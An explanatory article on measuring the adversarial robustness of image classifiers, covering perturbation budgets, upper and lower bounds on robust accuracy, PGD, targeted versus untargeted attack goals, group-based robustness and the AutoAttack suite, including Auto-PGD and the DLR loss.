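# Evaluating adversarial robustness with targeted attacks and ensemble attack suites

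## What does it mean to measure robustness by attacking a model?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, and they usually measure it by attacking the model. A program searches for a small change to each test image that makes the model misclassify it, and the score is the share of images that the model still gets right. The score therefore depends on both the model and how good the search was.

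A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a raw score, or logit, for each class. It chooses the class with the highest logit. The softmax function can then turn the logits into probabilities without changing their order. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier chooses the wrong class, even though the correct class has not changed. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that Google's image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by altering each value in the image by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

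### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one, so every measurement starts from a perturbation set Δ, which contains the changes δ that an attack may add to an input x. Usually Δ holds every change whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most some budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed.

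The most common setting is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store each red, green or blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attack raise or lower every value independently by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses this budget and also an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attack could change a single value by 127 steps, but it could not change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps each, because that change has a length of about 1.74.

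The budget has to be small enough that no allowed change alters the true label. Even then, norm balls only roughly represent what a real attacker might do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They offer a narrower defense of the practice, which is that a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, even though a model that resists small ℓp changes may still fail against realistic ones.

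Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker uses the model's internals, above all its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker has less information. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the output probabilities, those who see only the predicted class, and those who build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer. Evaluators mostly assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

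The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem, where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its loss, a number that grows as the model does worse:

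min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Write C(x) for the class that the model predicts for x, and let the test set contain N images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. Robust accuracy is

RA = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The words "for every" carry the weight. A single bad δ is enough to lose the image, however many harmless ones surround it. Since "no change" is also in Δ, robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

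Random testing is a poor way to check a condition like this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Testing every possible input is also impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 17 possible settings within 8/255, which gives roughly 10 to the power 3,780 neighbours.

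For a linear model, the worst-case change to an input can be computed directly, without searching for an attack. If a classifier chooses between two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of w·x + b, the worst ℓ∞ change of size ε shifts every input value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin y(w·x + b). The margin falls by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so an input is robust if its margin is larger than that. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this worst case to a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%, and because no stronger attack exists at that ε, the model's robust accuracy was about 1%.

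Finding the worst case exactly is easy for a linear model but becomes hard with just one hidden layer. Most modern networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit's input crosses zero, the network is linear and the worst case is easy to find. But m units can combine in up to 2ᵐ on-off patterns, and the worst case may occur in any of them. Croce and colleagues describe the exact computation as NP-hard for ℓp balls "even for single-layer neural networks". NP-hard means that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, and "single-layer" must mean one hidden layer here, since the purely linear case is easy.

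Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that checking whether a ReLU network's output stays below a threshold is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard for questions of the form "does no bad input exist?"), even with one hidden layer and one output. Their proof works for any set of inputs that contains an open region, including ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls, so the difficulty comes from the network rather than from an unusual choice of perturbation set. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) contains a similar hardness result for one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units, so the difficulty is not specific to ReLU units.

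Even approximating the smallest change that causes an error can be hard. For changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to find the smallest one to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. They also note that exact methods at the time could take a few hours to check a single input on a network with 300 hidden neurons.

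Evaluators therefore bound robust accuracy from two sides. An attack A picks one altered image A(xᵢ) from the allowed set, and the evaluator reports the share that the model still gets right:

Acc(A) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

If the model misclassifies A(xᵢ), anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on that image. A correct classification shows only that this attack found no adversarial example for xᵢ, though one may still exist. Acc(A) is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

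A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input may take and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. If the lowest possible logit of the true class is higher than the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted class. But these ranges are wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify many robust inputs.

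*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds for the same CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. A verifier proved 35.84% of the images robust, and AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, failed on 36.69%. The true figure lies between these two, which are 0.85 points apart. This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern the worst possible network. Melis and colleagues trained this one to be easy to verify, which reduced its ordinary accuracy to only 53.69%.

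The same paper also reports results for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. It reached 73.55% ordinary accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, better on both counts. But the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so the attack score is nearly all the evidence of robustness for a model like this.

The field also ranks models by their accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench catalogue at 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. This result shows that changes of at most 8 steps per value are enough to make the model wrong on at least 24.72% of the test images, but it does not show that the other 75.28% are safe.

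Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that high scores may reflect "strong defenses or weak attacks", and the score alone isn't enough to determine which. An attack that misses adversarial examples always makes the model look more robust than it is, whereas sampling error in ordinary test accuracy can go either way. Sampling error also shrinks as the test set grows, but reducing the error from missed adversarial examples takes a better search.

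Sometimes a reported robustness score is too high to be correct. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier evaluation that used only a weak one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly for every class.

### Projected gradient descent

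That one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear model, this is the exact worst case. On a deep network, the gradient is only accurate close to the input, so a single large step may not raise the loss much.

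Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry and colleagues used, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input, and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer.)

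In a two-pixel example on the 0–255 scale, the original values are (100, 200), the budget is ε = 8 and the step size is α = 2. The first pixel must stay between 92 and 108, and the second between 192 and 208. After a few steps, the attack has reached (107, 196), where the gradient is (0.03, −0.09). Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, and darkening the second raises it three times as fast. The sign function keeps only the directions, (+1, −1), so the step leads to (109, 194). The first value is now 9 away from its original, which exceeds the budget, so the projection moves it back to 108. The second value is within its limits, so the new point is (108, 194). The loss has gone up by roughly 0.03 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 0.21.

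Under ℓ∞, each pixel has its own limit, regardless of how much the others change, so the attack can ignore the size of the gradient at each pixel and use only its sign. Under ℓ2, the pixels share a single limit, so the attack follows the gradient's actual direction, and the projection shrinks the whole change back to length ε if it is longer. In both cases, the attack must also keep pixel values within the valid range for an image.

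Mądry and colleagues' results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model show how much the attack's search matters. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8 pixel-value steps, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 iterations, and 45.8% under PGD with 20. All three attack scores are valid upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, so only the lowest is worth quoting.

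An evaluator wants to know whether the model's decision is wrong, but PGD can't optimise this directly because it needs a gradient to follow. The quantity is 0 until the decision flips and 1 afterwards, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks therefore optimise a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class.

Cross-entropy can be higher at a point the model classifies correctly than at one it gets wrong. Suppose that at one point the true class has probability 0.30 and the other nine classes share the rest evenly. The model is right, and the loss is 1.20. At a second point the true class has 0.45 and another class has 0.50, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the point with the higher loss would keep the first and discard the error. A margin loss, the highest logit among the wrong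 classes minus the logit of the true class, avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. A search that uses it can still get stuck before it finds an error.

A loss surface has many local peaks, so where PGD ends up depends on where it starts. Evaluators therefore start from a random point in the allowed set and often repeat the run from several others, counting an image as broken if any run succeeds. On Mądry and colleagues' model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty.

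The same paper also reports running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the paper conjectures from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The evidence is weaker than the number of restarts suggests, because every run used the same loss and the same update rule, and a weakness in either would affect all of them. The conjecture has held up fairly well for adversarially trained models but was badly wrong for many other defences.

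Uesato and colleagues reduced several published defences to near-zero accuracy with an attack that does not use the model's gradients. Some of these defences had made the gradients useless without removing the errors, which is called gradient masking. Two years later Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 models from recent conference papers and got lower scores than originally reported for nearly all of them, often by more than ten points. They blamed PGD's fixed step size, its reliance on cross-entropy, and the habit of testing only with PGD or weaker attacks. They introduced AutoAttack, which runs several different attacks with preset settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it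 was the strongest possible attack.

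## How does a targeted attack differ from an untargeted one, and what does each measure?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and every robustness score so far has counted success this way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. For example, an attacker who wants a face-recognition system to identify them as a bank manager gains nothing if it identifies them as a customer.

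Both attacks are optimisation problems. Write zₖ(x) for the logit of class k, y for the correct class and t for the target. With a fixed budget, the attacker searches the allowed set Δ for the change δ that maximises one of these quantities:

Untargeted: max over k ≠ y of zₖ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

Targeted: z_t(x + δ) − max over k ≠ t of zₖ(x + δ)

An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class beats the correct one, which means the margin loss (the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit) is above zero. A targeted attack succeeds only when the logit of the target class t is higher than that of every other class, including the other wrong ones. Suppose an altered image has logits of 2.0 for the correct class, 2.5 for the target and 3.0 for a third class. The untargeted attack has succeeded by a margin of 1.0, but the targeted attack is still 0.5 short.

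The attacker can also leave the budget open and look for the smallest change that works, which is called a minimum-norm attack:

Untargeted: d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) ≠ y

Targeted: d_t(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) = t

In both cases x + δ must still be a valid image. The two forms are equivalent at any given budget, because a successful change of size ε or less exists exactly when the distance is at most ε. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of images with d(x) > ε, and targeted robustness is the share with d_t(x) > ε. A real attack may miss the smallest change that works, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the true distance.

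In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rewrote the targeted minimum-norm problem so that gradient descent could handle it. Their attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f is zero or below exactly when the model chooses the target class t. The constant c weights reaching the target against keeping the change small. The attack fails if c is too low and makes a larger change than it needs if c is too high, so they searched for the smallest c that worked. They tried seven versions of f and found that the worst, cross-entropy, needed changes about three times as large as the best.

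### Two meanings of "targeted"

The word "targeted" can describe the attacker's goal or search method. With a targeted goal, only the chosen class counts as a success. A targeted search steers towards one wrong class at a time, but any error it finds along the way counts. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the second sense, where the target "serves only to guide the trajectory". Evaluators run targeted searches because these sometimes find errors that an untargeted search misses.

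Many published results combine a targeted attack with an untargeted measure of success. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested their defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran PGD towards a random target class for each image, but reported ordinary accuracy on the altered images. If the target was "teapot" and the model predicted the wrong breed of dog, the attack still counted as a success. Their score of 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, though probably a loose one, because each attack targeted a single class that might have been hard to reach.

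The targeted success rate is the share of images for which the model's answer is the chosen target:

TSR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ C(A(xᵢ, tᵢ)) = tᵢ ]

Here A(xᵢ, tᵢ) is the image the attack produces when the target is class tᵢ. The model's accuracy under attack can be lower than 100% minus this rate. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports both figures for one ImageNet model at a budget of 16/255. The attack reached its random target on 98.6% of images, and the model was still correct on 0.6%. On the remaining 0.8%, the model chose a wrong class other than the target. Those images count as attack failures under a targeted goal but as model failures under an untargeted one.

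### Why a model never looks less robust under a targeted goal

Any change that makes the model choose t also makes it wrong. The untargeted distance is therefore the smallest of the targeted distances:

d(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

So d(x) can't exceed d_t(x) for any target. On the same images and at the same budget, the share that survives a targeted attack is at least as high as robust accuracy, however the evaluator picks the targets. With two classes, this share equals robust accuracy because there is only one wrong class to target.

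This holds for the true values, but the results of a real attack can appear to contradict it. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run. The additional errors found this way also count as untargeted errors, so the evaluator should lower the robust accuracy to include them.

The same ordering can make "stronger" and "weaker" confusing. Engstrom and colleagues note that an attack that can produce a chosen answer is stronger than one that can only produce some error, but a defence that stops only targeted attacks is weaker than one that stops untargeted attacks. They were responding to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), in which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow trained a model to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks, up from a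 previous best of 1.5%.

Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because many ImageNet classes are nearly alike, and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of dog into a very similar one. They cited earlier advice that targeted accuracy is more meaningful on this dataset. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the advice was about evaluating attacks and did not justify using targeted accuracy to show that a defence is secure. Both points are reasonable. Confusing two terriers may be harmless, but a model that withstands only attacks towards distant classes could still make many errors that matter.

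In this case, the choice of goal made little difference. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, compared with at most 10 in the original tests, and the publicly released model's accuracy fell to 0.6% with random targets and 0.1% without targets. The short search in the original tests seems to have been the main problem, although Kannan and colleagues said their 27.9% accuracy came from other models they had not released.

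### How the choice of target changes the score

An evaluator with a targeted goal still has to decide which wrong class to aim for. One option is to draw it at random. Another is to take the least likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability on the unaltered image. Kannan and colleagues used both. Carlini and Wagner instead attacked towards every wrong class and separated three cases:

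- In the best case, they kept the class that was easiest to reach.
- In the average case, they picked a wrong class at random.
- In the worst case, they kept the class that was hardest to reach.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view, so the best case is the untargeted distance. The hardest class to target may differ from the class the model rates least likely. An evaluator can identify the least likely class from the model's output before attacking, but must try every target class to find the hardest.

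Carlini and Wagner tested their ℓ2 attack on ordinary models with no defence. It reached its target on every image in every case, so the results differed by target only in how much the images had to be changed. The distances below are averages, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
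| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target class needed a change about twice as large as the easiest on MNIST, three times as large on CIFAR-10 and seven times as large on ImageNet. The ImageNet extremes were estimated from a sample of 100 target classes, so the full gap is probably wider. When the change was measured by the number of altered pixels instead, the ImageNet averages were 48 for the easiest class, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest.

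With a weaker attack, the choice of target also changes the success rate. Carlini and Wagner ran the one-step fast gradient sign method on the CIFAR-10 model with whatever step size worked best. It reached the easiest target class on 99% of images, a random one on 51% and the hardest on 1%. Any one of these numbers alone could mislead a reader about how often the attack works.

Random targets are also a problem because some classes are much easier to reach than others. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes that a model is easier to fool into classifying a cat as a dog than as an airplane, and reports that results varied with the random draw. As an alternative, it describes choosing the target by its rank in the model's predictions.

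*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used the public image-and-text model CLIP to build attacks on other classifiers, and measured how much the success rate varied with the target class. On one classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". "Road" was also the hardest of the five tested targets for each of the other four classifiers, with success rates between 15.5% and 26.5%. The paper explains that models recognise some classes by colours or broad patterns that a small change can't easily imitate.

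*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) found that success also varied with the class of the original image, and that the best starting class for one target was not always the best for another. A larger test set reduces the effect of random sampling, but the average success rate still depends on which pairs of starting and target classes are included.

### A worked example

Consider four images that a model classifies correctly, each with three possible wrong answers. The smallest changes that reach those answers, in units of 1/255, are:

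- (4, 9, 15) for image A
- (7, 10, 12) for image B
- (9, 11, 20) for image C
- (12, 13, 14) for image D

With a budget of ε = 8, an untargeted attack succeeds on image A, whose nearest wrong class is 4 away, and on image B, whose nearest is 7 away. It fails on C and D, so robust accuracy is 50%. Robustness to the average target is higher, at 83%, because those two distances are the only ones within the budget and attacks fail on the other ten of the twelve pairs of an image and a wrong class. The hardest target classes for the four images are 15, 12, 20 and 14 away, all beyond the budget, so robustness to the hardest target is 100%.

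| Measure | Robustness at ε = 8 | Robustness at ε = 12 | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (easiest class) | 50% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Average target | 83% | 33% | 11.3 |
| Hardest target | 100% | 75% | 15.3 |

An evaluator who drew one random target for each image could get 50%, 75% or 100% at ε = 8, depending on whether the draw picked the nearest class for A and for B. The average over many draws would be 83%.

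The average-target score also tends to rise with the number of classes, even if the model is no harder to fool. If every ImageNet image had exactly one wrong class within the attacker's reach, robust accuracy would be 0%, because the attacker could always cause an error. But a random target would be out of reach 998 times out of 999, so average-target robustness would be 99.9%.

Untargeted robust accuracy is the right measure when any error is harmful or when the evaluator doesn't know which errors an attacker would want. Average-target robustness is suited to attackers who need a specific answer unrelated to the image, such as a person trying to pass as one particular stranger. If the evaluator already knows which answer the attacker wants, testing that answer makes more sense than averaging over all of them.

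Robustness to the hardest target is useful mainly for measuring the attacker's control. When an attack reaches even the hardest class, the attacker can make the model give any answer for that image. A high score gives a defender little assurance, because it rules out only complete control. In the example, the score is 100% at a budget large enough to make the model misclassify half the images.

### Attackers who would accept any of several answers

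Many real attackers want one of several specific errors, a goal that falls between those of untargeted and targeted attacks. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) generalizes this idea with a cost matrix, a table that gives the harm of misclassifying each class as each other class. A zero means that the defender doesn't mind that error.

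*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) measures whether an attacker can make a model misclassify members of one set of classes as members of another. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants cars to brake suddenly. Altering a speed-limit sign helps if the car classifies it as a stop, no-entry or no-vehicles sign, or as a limit of at most half the real one. Three classes meet this condition for a 20 km/h sign, and seven do for a 120 km/h sign.

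For a single image x from a source class, let T be its set of harmful answers. The distance that matters is then

d_T(x) = min over t in T of d_t(x)

and group-based robustness is the share of source images with d_T(x) > ε. If T contains every wrong class, this is the untargeted measure, and if T contains only one class, it is the targeted measure. In the four-image example, suppose that the nearest wrong class to each image is harmless and the other two are harmful. The distances that matter become 9, 10, 11 and 13, and group-based robustness at ε = 8 is 100%, even though robust accuracy is 50%.

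Lin and colleagues' full definition also covers attacks that need several images at once. In their example, a bank vault opens only when a face-recognition system identifies three different members of staff. A group of burglars must impersonate all three, and can choose which burglar impersonates whom. Scoring each image separately cannot give the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

Lin and colleagues tested this case on an adversarially trained face-recognition model with 60 identities. The attacker could change only the pixels inside a drawn-on pair of glasses. The model's untargeted robust accuracy was 45.43%. They then made four random choices of five burglars and five staff, and let one burglar impersonate more than one person. The model kept the vault shut in 25%, 27%, 84% and 73% of trials in the four cases. So the same model was fairly safe or quite unsafe depending on who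 the burglars and staff were, and this variation was not visible in the single untargeted score.

For the traffic signs, Lin and colleagues trained 100 models that differed only in their random starting weights for each combination of network design and norm. Across most combinations, group-based robustness correlated only weakly (between −0.4 and 0.4) with accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. They conclude that the usual measures can't substitute for group-based robustness. This is good evidence for choosing between models of the same kind, but weaker evidence about very different defences, because models trained in the same way have similar untargeted scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation.

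Untargeted robustness counts harmless errors as failures, and it usually covers every class of image, including those that no attacker would start from. Targeted robustness with a random target doesn't account for the attacker's ability to switch to another harmful class. On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues compared attacks aimed at one randomly chosen harmful class with attacks that could aim for any class in the harmful set. With about the same effort, the flexible attacks succeeded between 7 and 42 times as often.

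One of these flexible attacks raises the logit of whichever harmful class currently has the highest one. With 50 harmful classes, it took about 5 seconds on a batch of ten ImageNet images, compared with 280 seconds for an exhaustive search that attacks each class separately. On the face data, however, the flexible attacks achieved 0.30 to 1.21 times the success rate of the exhaustive search. An evaluator who relied on them alone could therefore miss most of the successful attacks in some cases. The values above 1 mean that the exhaustive search misses some too.

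Knowing which errors matter can also help the defender. Lin and colleagues changed adversarial training so that, on attacked images of burglars, it penalised the model only for mistaking a burglar for a member of staff, not for mistaking one burglar for another. In the four vault trials, robustness rose from 25% to 89%, 27% to 65%, 84% to 97% and 73% to 84%, while average accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same. Each model protects only the staff it was trained to protect, and only from the burglars it was trained against, so the method works only if the defender can identify both groups in advance.

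The same ordering of measures holds for proofs of robustness. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, worked with a classifier that adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer. The method certifies a radius within which no ℓ2 change can alter that answer:

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the probability of the correct answer under noise, p_B is the probability of the most likely wrong answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If only some errors matter, p_B can instead be the probability of the most likely harmful answer, which is never larger than that of the most likely wrong answer. Suppose σ = 0.5, the correct class has probability 0.80, a harmless wrong class 0.15 and the only harmful class 0.02. The radius is then 0.47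 against any error and 0.72 against the harmful one. Xin and colleagues proved that the radius for a single target is at least as large as the radius for a group containing it, which is at least as large as the radius for all errors.

### What a published score has to state

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether an attack is targeted or untargeted. This is necessary, but a reader also needs to know how the evaluator chose the target and which answers counted as a success. Xie and colleagues, for example, used random targets but measured ordinary accuracy, which counts any wrong answer as an error, whether or not it matches the target.

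*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports how often the model gave the target answer under a random-target attack. For an untargeted attack and one that tries every class in turn, it reports the model's remaining accuracy. A higher number is bad for the model under the random-target attack but good under the other two, so readers can't interpret the results unless each number is labelled with what it measures.

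"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" reports a headline accuracy of 47% on ImageNet under an untargeted attack at 4/255. Xie and colleagues reported 42.6% on ImageNet under 2,000 steps of PGD with random targets and a budget of 16/255. The larger budget makes their test harder for the model, but the random targets make it easier. The two numbers therefore don't show which model is more robust, and no formula converts one into the other. Comparing the models would require running the same attack on both, with the same budget and the same rule for success.

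The choice of test images can also distort a comparison. Carlini and Wagner note that if a model is 80% accurate on unaltered images, the easiest-class attack needs no change on the other 20%. Including those images lowers the average distance and raises the untargeted success rate, even though the attack did not cause those errors. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner kept only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. In a targeted attack, an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a success only if the wrong answer is already the target or the attack changes the prediction to the target.

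## What attacks go into a standard suite, and how does each one work?

AutoAttack, the suite that RobustBench uses for its leaderboard, consists of four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, an improved form of PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with the targeted DLR loss. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients.

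Croce and Hein picked attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Auto-PGD addresses PGD's fixed step size, DLR and FAB address the weaknesses of the cross-entropy loss, and Square Attack addresses gradient masking.

### Auto-PGD

An attack with a fixed step size can overshoot the maxima of the loss if the step is too large, or stay near its starting point if the step is too small, and the best size differs from model to model. Auto-PGD therefore starts with a very large step and halves it when progress slows.

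Under an ℓ∞ budget, each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous movement:

uᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · (uᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ) + (1 − α) · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

Here η is the step size and Π is again the projection onto the allowed set. The symbol α, which was the step size in the earlier PGD formula, is now the weight on the new step. Croce and Hein set it to 0.75, so the momentum term carries over a quarter of the previous movement.

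The initial step is 2ε, the full width of each pixel's allowed range. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 and the budget is 8, so it can range from 92 to 108 and the first step is 16. The last iteration moved it from 92 to 108, and the gradient now points down. Plain PGD would move it back to 92, and it could keep alternating between the two values. With momentum, the new value is 108 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 16 = 100, the middle of the range.

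Auto-PGD considers halving the step only at certain checkpoints, which depend on the total number of iterations N. They fall at ⌈pⱼ · N⌉ (rounded up to a whole number), where p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

The first period takes up 22% of the run, and each later one is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the periods last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack uses the long early periods to explore the allowed set with large steps, then uses the short later ones to refine what it has found.

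At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size alone, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, the step size passes the 75% test if at least 17 of the 22 iterations raised the loss. The other condition detects an attack that keeps passing this test without making progress. The loss could rise slightly on three steps out of four, then drop back to its earlier value on the fourth.

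After halving its step size, the attack restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps search a smaller area, which should be the most promising one. With a budget of 8 pixel levels, a run that halves the step size at every checkpoint through the 93rd iteration reduces it from 16 levels to one eighth of a level.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Each version used one of three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε), with or without momentum, and all the attacks had the same number of iterations and restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with the DLR loss.

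With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy only slightly more than the best single version of PGD did, to 54.00% rather than 54.84%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step-size rule. The main benefit of the rule is that it removes the need to search for a good step size on each new model.

On most of the models where some version of PGD won, the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss surface so badly that following it carefully doesn't help, and that PGD with such a large step works as a kind of informed random search.

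### Cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses

Suppose a model with four classes gives an image the logits (5, 3, 2, 0), and the first class is correct. Write z₍₁₎ for the highest logit, z₍₂₎ for the next highest, and so on. An attack could try to raise any of these losses:

Cross-entropy: −z_y + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Margin: max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

DLR: −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

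Targeted DLR: −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The margin loss is 3 − 5 = −2. DLR (difference of logits ratio) divides that margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, which gives −2/(5 − 2) = −2/3. Targeted DLR towards the second class is −2/(5 − 1) = −1/2.

If every logit is ten times larger, the model makes exactly the same decisions on every image, so its robust accuracy can't change. But two of the losses do:

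| Loss | Logits (5, 3, 2, 0) | Logits (50, 30, 20, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.000000002 |
| Margin | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Targeted DLR, second class | −1/2 | −1/2 |

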